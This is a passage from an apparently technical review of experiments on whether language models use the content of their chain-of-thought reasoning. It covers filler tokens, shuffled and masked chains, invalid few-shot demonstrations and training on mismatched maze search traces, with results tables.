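| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME | 23.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
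| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 11.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Changing the activations directly raises scores by about as much as inserting slashes does, as expected if the slashes work through a general shift in activations. The gains are small, and the AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Both methods also need tuning. When Shi and colleagues replaced the slashes with question marks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 fell to 69.6%, even at the best length. The two methods could raise scores for different reasons. The gains may come from the solutions the models write, since changing the activations made those solutions more varied.

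Position also matters here, but in the opposite way from Brauer and colleagues' experiments. Slashes at the end of the input reduced accuracy to zero because the model kept writing slashes. This formatting failure doesn't show that computation at those positions is useless. Brauer and colleagues avoided it by including filler in their solved examples and putting "Answer:" after the filler.

### Where each explanation holds

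Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so neither explanation can cover every case. The model can't work on the question at slashes that come before it, so any gain from them must come from a general effect. Dots after the question can't change the vectors at the question's own tokens, which is where Shi and colleagues locate the benefit. At most, the dots could change the vectors at the few tokens between them and the answer.

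For DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on Brauer and colleagues' tasks, work on the problem is the better explanation. It probably also applies to Claude Opus 4.5, which gained far more on multiplication from pauses after the question than before it. A general shift better explains Qwen3-235B's gains on multiplication. But when Qwen3-235B counted variables, its filler contained information about the answer, so the explanation may depend on the task as well as the model.

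Both effects could also contribute to the same gain. The transplants show that the filler's contents influence DeepSeek V3's answers, but not that they account for the whole rise from 31% to 61% on the equations. Blocking the filler from attending to the question in that experiment would help separate the two effects. If accuracy fell to 31%, the whole gain would depend on information from the question. If it fell only to 40%, a general effect could account for 9 of the 30 points.

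## Scrambling, masking and replacing a finished chain of thought

Filler experiments give a model meaningless text in place of reasoning. In other experiments, the model writes a chain of thought, the experimenter damages it, and the model has to answer from the damaged text. Most kinds of damage keep the length roughly the same, so a loss of accuracy suggests that the model was using some of the text's content.

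*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical chain. The problem is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b, these numerals mean b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. It must also be greater than 16 because b is above 9, which leaves 28 and 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70. The model then checks its work and repeats itself a good deal, and 70 appears seven times in the chain.

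An experimenter could cut this chain off after the 56, put its lines in random order, or blank out every 70. A model that still answers 70 didn't need the missing part to do so, but the model that wrote the chain may have needed it to reach that answer.

### Cuts, mistakes and paraphrases

Lanham and colleagues, whose filler test found no gain from dots, introduced several of these tests in 2023. In the truncation test, they cut each chain, which averaged four sentences, after every sentence in turn and made the model choose an option immediately. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, removing the whole chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The model already scored 82% to 96% on the science questions without reasoning, so the chain had little to change.

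A model's answers can also depend on its reasoning when that reasoning barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a logic test, truncating the chain of thought changed more answers than on any other task except AQuA, but the full chain raised accuracy by only 1 point.

In the mistake test, Lanham and colleagues inserted an error into the chain of thought and let the model continue from there. Averaged over the positions of the error, answers changed about half the time on AQuA and 7% of the time on the easiest science questions. In the paraphrase test, they reworded the beginning of each chain and again let the model continue, and accuracy stayed about the same. They didn't reword whole chains because the last sentences almost always state the answer, which the model would have repeated. Truncation has a similar problem, since cutting the last sentence can remove the answer along with a step of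 reasoning.

A model can recover from damage to its chain of thought if it can keep writing. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine reasoning models on problems that all nine had solved. The researchers inserted random characters, Wikipedia text or a wrong step into each model's own chain and let the model continue. The models mostly still reached the right answer, but the inserted material could more than triple the length of their reasoning.

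To test what a model can get from the text of a chain of thought alone, experimenters have to stop it from reasoning again. When Chen and colleagues deleted the whole chain but let the models write freely, OLMo 3.1 32B solved 28% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, a high-school maths competition, and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 46%. Both models scored 0% when the researchers added the words "Thus, the answer is", which made them answer immediately. All of the team's results below come from answers forced this way.

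### Shuffled lines, words and tokens

Chen and colleagues tested these two models and GPT-OSS-120B, all open-weight, and gave each model its own chains. They used the 30 AIME problems, with ten chains per problem, as well as programming problems from CodeElo and four-option graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. The table gives the percentage correct for OLMo, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, in that order.

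| What the model reads | AIME 2025 | CodeElo | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact chain | 78 / 91 / 89 | 56 / 50 / 63 | 58 / 71 / 79 |
| Lines shuffled | 78 / 91 / 90 | 46 / 43 / 61 | 56 / 71 / 79 |
| Words shuffled within each line | 72 / 91 / 90 | 4 / 36 / 66 | 55 / 70 / 79 |
| All words shuffled | 78 / 62 / 90 | 0 / 31 / 27 | 48 / 56 / 70 |
| All tokens shuffled | 1 / 3 / 16 | 13 / 27 / 21 | 27 / 44 / 56 |
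| Random words | 0 / 3 / 3 | 15 / 21 / 21 | 22 / 39 / 47 |
| Random tokens | 0 / 13 / 0 | 11 / 14 / 18 | 28 / 37 / 49 |
| No reasoning | 0 / 4 / 0 | 8 / 22 / 0 | 36 / 44 / 47 |

Shuffling the lines lowered no model's AIME score by more than 0.4 points. This may be because some lines, such as "Thus answer 70." in the example chain, are just as informative in any position.

More surprisingly, OLMo and DeepSeek lost no accuracy when all the words were shuffled, while GPT-OSS lost 29 points. This may be partly because of how words were defined. If words are separated by spaces, "9\*21+7" is one word, so a small piece of the calculation survives the shuffle. Shuffling tokens breaks up such expressions as well as ordinary words, and accuracy drops to between 1% and 16%.

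Chen and colleagues write that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a point for all models in all three domains. Their results support this on AIME and, for two of the three models, on the science questions. On code, however, shuffling lines lowered scores by 9.6 points for OLMo, 6.9 for GPT-OSS and 2.5 for DeepSeek. With all words shuffled, OLMo solved 0.25% of the programming problems, or one in 408, fewer than the 8% it solved without reasoning.

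Much of this difference probably comes from the kind of answer each task requires. An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000 that usually appears in the chain, often several times. A programming task requires an entire program, and the order of its lines and symbols matters, so a model given a shuffled draft has to reassemble it.

The researchers also compared OLMo with its base version, which has only been pretrained. With lines shuffled, the base model scored 78.7% on AIME and the finished model 78.0%. Their scores on intact chains were also nearly equal. The base model is unlikely to reason that well itself, which suggests that it was given the finished model's chains. Chen and colleagues conclude that tolerance for shuffling comes from pretraining. But on code, with words shuffled within each line, the base model solved 35% of the problems and the finished model only 4%, so later training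 seems to have made OLMo less tolerant of that kind of damage.

### Hiding the digits, the letters or the answer

For GPT-OSS on AIME, the researchers also masked parts of the chain by replacing characters with black squares. They did this both with the lines in order and with the lines shuffled.

| What they masked | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| All letters | 96.0 | 90.6 |
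| The correct answer, wherever it appears | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| All letters and the answer | 68.1 | 51.8 |
| All digits, and so the answer too | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Masking the answer lowered the score by 18 points, so for some problems the model needs to see it. In most cases it can still find the answer from the rest of the chain. In the example, masking 70 leaves "21+49 = ■", and a large model can do that addition without writing anything. A score of 73.3% therefore doesn't mean the model can work through the whole problem from what is left, because the final step may be very short.

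The model needs the numbers but can mostly do without the prose. It solved nothing when every digit was masked, even though the words remained, and it did slightly better than with the intact chain when every letter was masked. The prose becomes useful when other information is missing. Shuffling the lines lowered the score by 16 points once the letters and the answer were both masked, but barely changed it otherwise.

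GPT-OSS could answer even without seeing the question. Removing the question but keeping the full chain lowered accuracy only from 91.3% to 89.3%. Masking the answer as well lowered it to 63.7%, and also masking the letters lowered it to 18.8%.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the model just picks the number that looks most like an answer or appears most often. They inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy stayed at 91.3% with the lines in order and fell from 90.9% to 86.3% with the lines shuffled, so the model doesn't just pick the most frequent number. But 123 was the false answer for every problem and didn't fit the calculations around it, so a plausible wrong answer would be a harder test.

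### How short the surviving pieces can be

In *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) tested steps between shuffling whole lines and shuffling single words. They cut each chain into blocks of two, three or more words and shuffled the blocks, keeping the order within each block. In their main comparison, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the chains and a weaker model, Qwen2.5-14B, read them. The researchers first deleted any sentence that stated the answer.

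The table gives the weaker model's accuracy on 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on MATH-Hard, a set of difficult maths problems without answer options.

| What the model reads | MMLU-Pro | Recovered share | MATH-Hard | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49.9 | 0 | 11.8 | 0 |
| All words shuffled | 69.6 | 0.57 | 36.8 | 0.41 |
| Two-word blocks | 75.9 | 0.76 | 49.5 | 0.62 |
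| Three-word blocks | 78.3 | 0.83 | 57.3 | 0.75 |
| Five-word blocks | 81.3 | 0.92 | 65.7 | 0.89 |
| Eight-word blocks | 83.1 | 0.97 | 70.2 | 0.97 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 | 0.98 | 70.8 | 0.98 |
| Intact chain | 84.2 | 1 | 72.3 | 1 |

On MMLU-Pro, individually shuffled words recover (69.6 − 49.9) / (84.2 − 49.9) = 0.57 of the gain. Keeping three words together raises the share to 0.83. The maths problems need longer pieces, presumably because an equation is longer than three words. Shuffled words did worse with some other pairs of models, and with one pair they recovered only 0.30 of the gain on MATH-Hard.

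In one question, for example, the model is given P(A) = 0.8, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A ∪ B) = 0.9 and has to find P(A ∩ B), the probability that both events happen. Shuffling the sentences left the equation "P(A ∩ B) = 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4" intact, and the model chose 0.4. When the words were shuffled instead, 0.4 was one number among many, and the model chose 0.2.

Wang and Wei ran several controls to test whether the model was merely copying the answer. The sentences declaring the answer made up 3% to 11% of the chain, and deleting them had little or no effect on accuracy. Deleting the correct value everywhere, even inside equations, caused a moderate drop but left most of the gain. Replacing it with a wrong option's value lowered accuracy further, but the model seldom chose that option.

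They also replaced each sentence with a short phrase containing its main terms, which made the chains 85% to 90% shorter. On MMLU-Pro and a medical exam, these phrases kept nearly all of the gain, so the number of tokens can't explain why the intact chain helps this reader.

Models tolerate shuffled reasoning better than shuffled questions. When Wang and Wei shuffled the question, the model needed much longer intact blocks to do well, probably because a question states each condition once, while a chain of thought repeats its important quantities.

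### Why random text of the same length matters

Shuffled reasoning differs from no reasoning in both content and number of positions. If a model does better with shuffled reasoning, the extra positions might account for the gain. Random text of the same length gives the model about as many positions but no information about the problem. If the gain came from computation alone, random text should help as much as shuffled reasoning.

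On AIME, the three models scored 0% to 3% when given random words and 62% to 90% when given the shuffled words of the original chain.

Chen and colleagues drew the random words for this control according to the word frequencies of "the reasoning chain", but they don't make clear which chain they mean. If they mean the chain for the same problem, the random text would contain mostly the same words as the shuffled text, and the two should score about the same. The frequencies therefore presumably come from many chains combined.

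The control also changes the interpretation of some other results. DeepSeek solved 0% of the programming problems with no reasoning and 27% with all the words of its chain shuffled, a recovered share of 0.43. But it solved 21% with random words, and against that baseline the shuffled chain recovers only 0.15 of the gain. The random words may have helped by adding computation, but the 0% is more likely a formatting failure, since DeepSeek solved only 4% of these problems without a chain even when it could write freely.

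Random text is unlike anything a model normally reads, so it may do harm that hides a benefit from the extra positions. OLMo scored 36% on the science questions with no reasoning and 22% with random words, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

Fluent text avoids this problem. Wang and Wei gave their models Wikipedia passages on the same topic as the chains and of about the same length, and the average gain was close to zero or slightly negative. This is also evidence against a simple form of cueing, in which any text about the right subject helps the model recall what it knows.

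In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) padded short solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, the padding changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. Fuller solutions scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded ones, though they were only slightly longer.

These controls rule out the idea that any extra tokens would be enough, but they don't rule out a small contribution from computation, such as the 6 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained from counting to 300. Wang and Reid point out that different text may also allow different computation, so a model could do work at positions holding useful numbers that it couldn't do at positions holding random words.

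### Writing a chain and reading one

All of these tests measure what a model needs to read an answer off a finished text, not what it needed to write that text. In the base problem, the model writing the solution had to find 56 before it could list the divisors, and it needed 28 and 56 before it could find 21 and 49. A model that reads the lines in random order has all of these numbers at once, even though finding them required working in order.

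Reading a finished chain can also take less serial computation than writing it. A model can process all the chain's positions in parallel, and a single pass may be enough because the tokens already contain the intermediate results.

Wang and Wei conclude that the gain comes from words that appear close together, not from the derivation as a whole. This is a fair conclusion about the model that read the reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B, which solved 12% of the MATH-Hard problems without reasoning and 71% when given a stronger model's sentences in random order. But Qwen2.5-14B didn't have to derive those solutions, because the stronger model had already done so in the usual order.

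Even a reader needs the lines in order when the lines themselves don't show where they belong. The rows in the cup-tracking example are BACDE, BECDA, BEADC and AEBDC. If someone shuffles them, the final arrangement is still there, but nothing marks it as the last, so the reader would have to go through the swaps again to find it.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested both the writing and the reading of reasoning steps in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on grade-school maths problems. In the writing test, Garcia stopped the model after each step and asked for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% when it finished. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4% after the first step, so it had not settled on an answer before it began to write.

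In the reading test, when the model received correct steps followed by a last line stating a wrong answer, it gave that wrong answer 63% of the time. When the steps were wrong and the last line was right, it scored 95%. The model needed the steps to reach an answer of its own, but it mostly ignored them when the last line stated one. The result was similar with chains the model had written itself, where it followed the wrong last line 69% of the time.

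Larger models were harder to mislead. Two 7-billion-parameter models followed the wrong line 98% to 100% of the time, but the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 followed it 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B only 1%. GPT-OSS-120B's resistance to the inserted 123s fits this pattern, although the sentences containing them were also less plausible.

Garcia's results are a problem for any test that damages one part of a chain to find out which steps matter. Most of the apparent importance of the last third of the chains came from the line stating the answer. When Garcia put errors into that third, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%, while errors in the first or middle third did no harm. After Garcia removed the answer line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

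Shuffling avoids part of this problem because it leaves each step unchanged. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer it to truncation and inserted mistakes for measuring how much an answer depends on the reasoning. They record how far the probability of the model's answer falls when the lines of its reasoning are shuffled. During reinforcement learning, they give correct solutions a higher reward if the fall is larger. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way scored 46.8% on unseen logic problems and games, compared with 41.8% when the reward depended only on correct answers and format.

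The higher score suggests that the measure picks out something useful, but it still tests how the model reads a finished chain. If every line of the chain states its result in full, shuffling the lines will hardly change the probability of the answer, even if the model could only have written them in their original order.

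## Prompts whose worked examples are invalid or irrelevant

The shuffling and masking experiments damage a finished chain of thought and make a model answer from it. Other experiments damage only the few-shot demonstrations in the prompt and let the model write its own reasoning about a new problem. In 2022 and 2023, several models did nearly as well after demonstrations with wrong steps as after correct ones. Because the wrong steps were in the prompt, the model's own steps could still be right, so these results don't show that the content of reasoning hardly matters.

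### One problem, four demonstrations

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote eight demonstrations in several ways. In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left.

| Version | Steps in the demonstration | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74, and 74 − 35 = 39 remain | 39 |
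| Invalid, on topic | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah; 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39 remain | 39 |
| Out of order | They ate 32 + 42 = 74 and had 32 left; Leah began with 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister with 35; the total was 42 | 39 |
| Irrelevant | Patricia's hair must reach 19 + 31 = 50 inches before a haircut; it is 29 inches now, so it must grow 50 − 29 = 21 | 21 |

The arithmetic in the invalid version is correct, but the operations are wrong, since the problem gives no reason to compare the sisters and the 6 has no source. Wang and colleagues made the out-of-order version by shuffling the numbers and the phrases separately, which left most of its sentences false as well as out of order. The irrelevant version reasons soundly about hair but gives the wrong answer to the question about chocolates, so it changes both the relevance of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer.

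They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 problems from GSM8K. They also tested its successor, text-davinci-003, along with PaLM and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained on data that included written solutions to such problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
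| Valid steps | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

Wang and colleagues write that invalid demonstrations keep 80–90% of the performance achieved with valid ones. That figure is a ratio of scores (for example, 39.5 / 48.5 = 81%), so it includes problems the model could solve without any steps. Measured as a share of the gain over prompting without steps, invalid demonstrations recover 73% for text-davinci-002 and 92% for text-davinci-003. For text-davinci-002, out-of-order demonstrations recover only 23% of the gain, and irrelevant ones do worse than no steps.

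Validity still made a difference to text-davinci-002. The valid and invalid demonstrations led to different outcomes on 196 of the 800 problems, and the valid ones won on 134 of those. Chance would produce such a lopsided split less than once in a million tries. Wang and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the two conditions differ systematically, mainly because the model made the same kinds of mistakes in both. (One of the eight invalid demonstrations also ends in a wrong answer, 37 golf balls instead of 33, which may account for a little of the loss.)

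### What the models wrote

Wang and colleagues also checked text-davinci-002's reasoning and found that, after invalid demonstrations, nearly all of its correct answers came from valid steps. The model's own text contained 43.9% of the intermediate numbers needed for each solution after valid demonstrations, 39.8% after invalid ones, 25.2% after out-of-order ones and 9.6% after irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell in the same order, as we would expect if the answers depend on what the model writes.

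The model did copy other faults. After irrelevant demonstrations, 15 of 20 sampled solutions were about something else, often cats and dogs or passengers on buses. When the demonstrations only had their phrases out of order, 14 of 20 solutions were jumbled too. One likely reason for the difference is that all eight irrelevant demonstrations change the subject, which is an obvious pattern to imitate, whereas the invalid ones contain different mistakes.

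These off-topic solutions are also evidence against the idea that extra tokens are enough. The model still wrote reasoning before it answered but scored 11.0%, compared with 15.4% for direct answers. However, a story about cats and dogs contains its own numbers, which could mislead the model and hide a small benefit of the added computation.

Flan-PaLM stayed on topic even when the demonstrations were irrelevant. Its steps contained 70.7% of the needed numbers, compared with 72.2% after valid demonstrations. It had already learned during training how to write a solution, so it depended little on the demonstrations.

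### False equations and false facts

Three months earlier, in *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) had tested demonstrations in which the arithmetic itself was wrong. They changed one feature of the demonstrations at a time and mainly used a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM.

| Demonstrations | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1 |
| Full steps | 27.4 |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7 |
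| False equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4 |
| Prose without the equations | 21.5 |
| Steps about different people and objects from the question | 16.6 |
| Equations without the prose | 10.0 |

Demonstrations with false equations recovered 0.83 of the gain, while those with only correct equations recovered none of it. One test problem asks how much a crocodile will grow in 13 years if it grows 8 inches in 4 years. After full demonstrations, the model found a rate of 2 inches a year and answered 26. After demonstrations with only equations, it followed their short format, skipped the step of finding the yearly rate, and wrote 8 × 13 = 104.

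The results were very different when the model had to judge whether a sentence about sports is plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line." In a valid demonstration, the reasoning is that Murray plays basketball and being perfect from the line is part of basketball, so the sentence is plausible. Accuracy was 71.1% with direct answers and 93.7% with valid demonstrations. When the demonstrations contained false facts, such as soccer in place of basketball, accuracy was only 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing.

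The answer to a sports question depends on whether the player and the action belong to the same sport. If a demonstration labels a sentence plausible when the sports differ, the model may learn the wrong rule. A false sum like 5 + 3 = 7 doesn't suggest another rule for addition, so the model can still use the arithmetic it already knows. This explanation is a guess, because Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh read samples of the model's output but did not score the validity of each step.

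### Invalid logic on harder tasks

Critics objected that these studies covered only a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection chosen for its difficulty. Each prompt had three demonstrations. One invalid demonstration evaluates "not ( ( not not True ) )" by dropping two of the three "nots", on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. This leaves "not True", which happens to give the right answer, False.

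On average, invalid demonstrations did almost as well as valid ones and better than direct answers, although results varied widely by task. Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in demonstrations that earlier researchers had written as valid, affecting at least three tasks. In one, −41 changes to −61 partway through a multiplication by −3, but the result is still 123, the correct product of −41 and −3.

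They conclude that valid reasoning in the prompt is not the main cause of the gain. Their results support this for Codex, but they scored only the final answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether Codex wrote valid steps, as text-davinci-002 did, or reached its answers in some other way.

### A phrase in place of examples

A model may not need demonstrations to start reasoning in writing. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, put a short phrase after each question, let text-davinci-002 continue, and then asked for the answer. The table gives the model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, with some of the 16 phrases they tried.

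| Phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7 |
| "First," | 77.3 |
| "Let's think" | 57.5 |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7 |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8 |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | 18.7 |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 17.5 |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5 |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | 9.3 |

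None of these phrases contains information about the problem, and each adds only a few tokens, so the 61-point gain from "Let's think step by step" must come mostly from what the model writes next. The phrase is a cue that works by getting the model to produce useful content. The low score for the phrase that asks for an incorrect answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have followed the instruction.

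Kojima and colleagues also gave the model demonstrations from a different task, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On AQuA, whose algebra problems are also multiple choice, these raised accuracy from 22.4% to 31.9%, while ordinary demonstrations raised it to 39.0%. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, they raised it from 17.7% to 27.0%, while ordinary demonstrations raised it to 88.2%. The gains are almost equal in points, but they are 57% of the gain from ordinary demonstrations on AQuA and only 13% on MultiArith. Kojima and colleagues take the larger share on AQuA as a sign that models mostly pick up the answer format. On MultiArith, the mismatched demonstrations did far worse than the single phrase "Let's think step by step", so demonstrations in the wrong format can keep a model from reasoning it is capable of.

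### What a demonstration teaches

Wang and colleagues suggest that demonstrations mainly show the model what its output should look like. A model can learn from the invalid version of Leah's problem to restate the quantities, write an equation in each sentence and finish with the answer. It can then follow that form on the cafeteria problem and write 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, using arithmetic it learned in pretraining.

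On this account, a demonstration affects the answer largely by changing the reasoning the model writes. Damaging the demonstration tests how much the model needs to learn from the prompt, but not whether it uses the steps it writes. When the demonstrations contained invalid steps, text-davinci-002 still wrote mostly valid reasoning before its answers.

If the demonstrations define the task, then a model shown eight invalid solutions should have produced another invalid one, and it failed to do so. Wang and colleagues worry that models may rely so heavily on prior knowledge that they ignore unusual but important information in a prompt.

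### Models that already know the form

Many newer models write out their steps without any demonstrations. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested several model families, including Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on GSM8K and a harder set of maths problems. The stronger models usually did as well or better without demonstrations, while older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still improved with them. Cheng and colleagues found this after fixing a scoring error that had made demonstrations seem more helpful on GSM8K than they were. The standard scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer, so it often missed answers that the model had put in a box, as instructed.

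Replacing half of the demonstrations' tokens with "XXX", or shuffling all their words, also did little harm to Qwen2.5 in most settings. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations, but their error counts suggest something weaker. Adding eight demonstrations barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score, but it did change which problems the model solved. The model missed 91 problems in both conditions, another 92 only without demonstrations, and another 91 only with them.

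The early findings therefore apply mainly to models that need a prompt to start writing steps. When valid demonstrations don't improve a model's performance, there is no gain for invalid ones to reproduce, so we learn little about why reasoning helps from comparing the two.

Even good demonstrations can hurt the performance of reasoning models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that few-shot prompting consistently lowers their model's performance, and they advise users to state the problem directly. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested few-shot prompting on five smaller reasoning models. For each question, they retrieved similar problems, with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, as demonstrations. On the 2025 AIME, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%.

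They found that the models sometimes treat the new problem as if it were the one in the demonstration. In one problem, people sit in a row of 16 chairs and nobody may have neighbors on both sides. This rules out only three people in a row, but the model forbade adjacent pairs, as the demonstration had. Another example, about numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22, is less convincing. They fault the model for borrowing the claim that the digits in odd and even positions each sum to 18, but that claim is also true of the new problem, because no other split of the digits passes the test for divisibility by 11.

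The researchers also let the model reason with a demonstration in view, then removed the demonstration before the model answered. Accuracy rose but stayed below the level without demonstrations. The model answered from only the question and its own reasoning, so the remaining harm must have come through that reasoning. The content of a demonstration can therefore matter a lot when the demonstration closely resembles the new problem.

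Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, found the opposite for a similar group of models. Demonstrations or the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy in 72% of their comparisons. With five demonstrations, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs went from 10.0% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, or from 3 problems solved to 13.

However, the scores without prompting were suspiciously low. The smallest model solved 5.7% of GSM8K's school problems but 14.4% of a much harder competition set, and many responses contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. At the other extreme, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 second thoughts, such as "Wait", per AIME problem, which suggests that it often got stuck in a loop. Demonstrations cut that average to fewer than 3. Much of the gain may come from getting the models to reason at a sensible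 length, which would again be an effect of the demonstrations' form.

Demonstrations can also supply information a model has no other way to get. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels from negative to positive. Its accuracy was 76.8% without demonstrations and 91.3% with 30. A capable model can work out the cafeteria problem from the question alone, but it may need labeled reviews to learn where one level ends and the next begins.

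## Training on wrong or mismatched reasoning traces

Invalid demonstrations in a prompt do limited harm to a model that can already write valid steps. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) instead trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes, pairing each problem with a trace from a different problem, so the models never saw valid steps for the one they were given. Some of these models did better than models trained on correct traces.

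### How a maze trace is written and checked

Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid in which some cells are walls. The model reads the positions of the start, the goal and the walls, and must write moves that lead from start to goal. The path doesn't have to be the shortest.

The training traces record runs of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored from, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. It scores each cell by adding the steps taken from the start to an estimate of the steps left. The estimate is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly moves the open cell with the lowest score to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbors to the open list, until the goal is on the closed list.

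Suppose the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5). The entry "close 1 3 c0 c3" means that A* has closed the start cell, which is 0 steps from the start and an estimated 3 from the goal. If the cell at (1, 4) is free, A* adds it to the open list, which the trace records as "create 1 4 c1 c2". The path comes after the trace, which often runs to thousands of tokens.

A checking program replays the model's trace and keeps its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if even one entry refers to a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects the trace if the model's final path differs from the one the search found. Trace validity here is the percentage of correct answers whose traces pass.

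### Traces from another maze

Valmeekam and colleagues built the swapped training data by shuffling the traces among the mazes while leaving each maze with its own correct path. A model trained on this data reads one maze, writes a search trace for a different maze, and then gives a path for the first.

The models were reduced versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with about 380 million parameters, and started from random weights. Each trained on 500,000 mazes of one type. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes consist of corridors without loops. In random-wall mazes, 30% to 50% of the cells are walls, and drunkard's-walk mazes resemble caves. The table gives the percentage of test mazes that each model solved, with trace validity in parentheses. The column headings name the mazes and traces each model trained on. The swapped models never wrote a valid trace.

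| Test mazes | Wilson, no trace | Wilson, correct | Wilson, swapped | Random walls, correct | Random walls, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 |

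On Wilson mazes, training on swapped traces produced the whole gain that training on correct traces did. On random-wall mazes, the model trained on swapped traces scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct ones. A second run from different starting weights gave 86.8% and 64.9%. But Valmeekam and colleagues report no model trained on random-wall mazes without traces, so it is unclear how much of the 89.1% required traces.

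The correct-trace models may have lost points by getting stuck in their own searches. Across the five maze types, 36% of the Wilson model's traces and 31% of the random-wall model's were malformed, compared with 10% and 4% for the swapped models. Some outputs ran to the 32,000-token limit without reaching a solution. A swapped model has less to get wrong because its trace only has to look like a search.

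For the Wilson model, a correct answer on a familiar maze nearly always came with a valid trace, but this link weakened on harder problems. A model trained on 50,000 mazes with traces of up to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, with a trace validity of 87.9%. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, with a trace validity of 51.8%.

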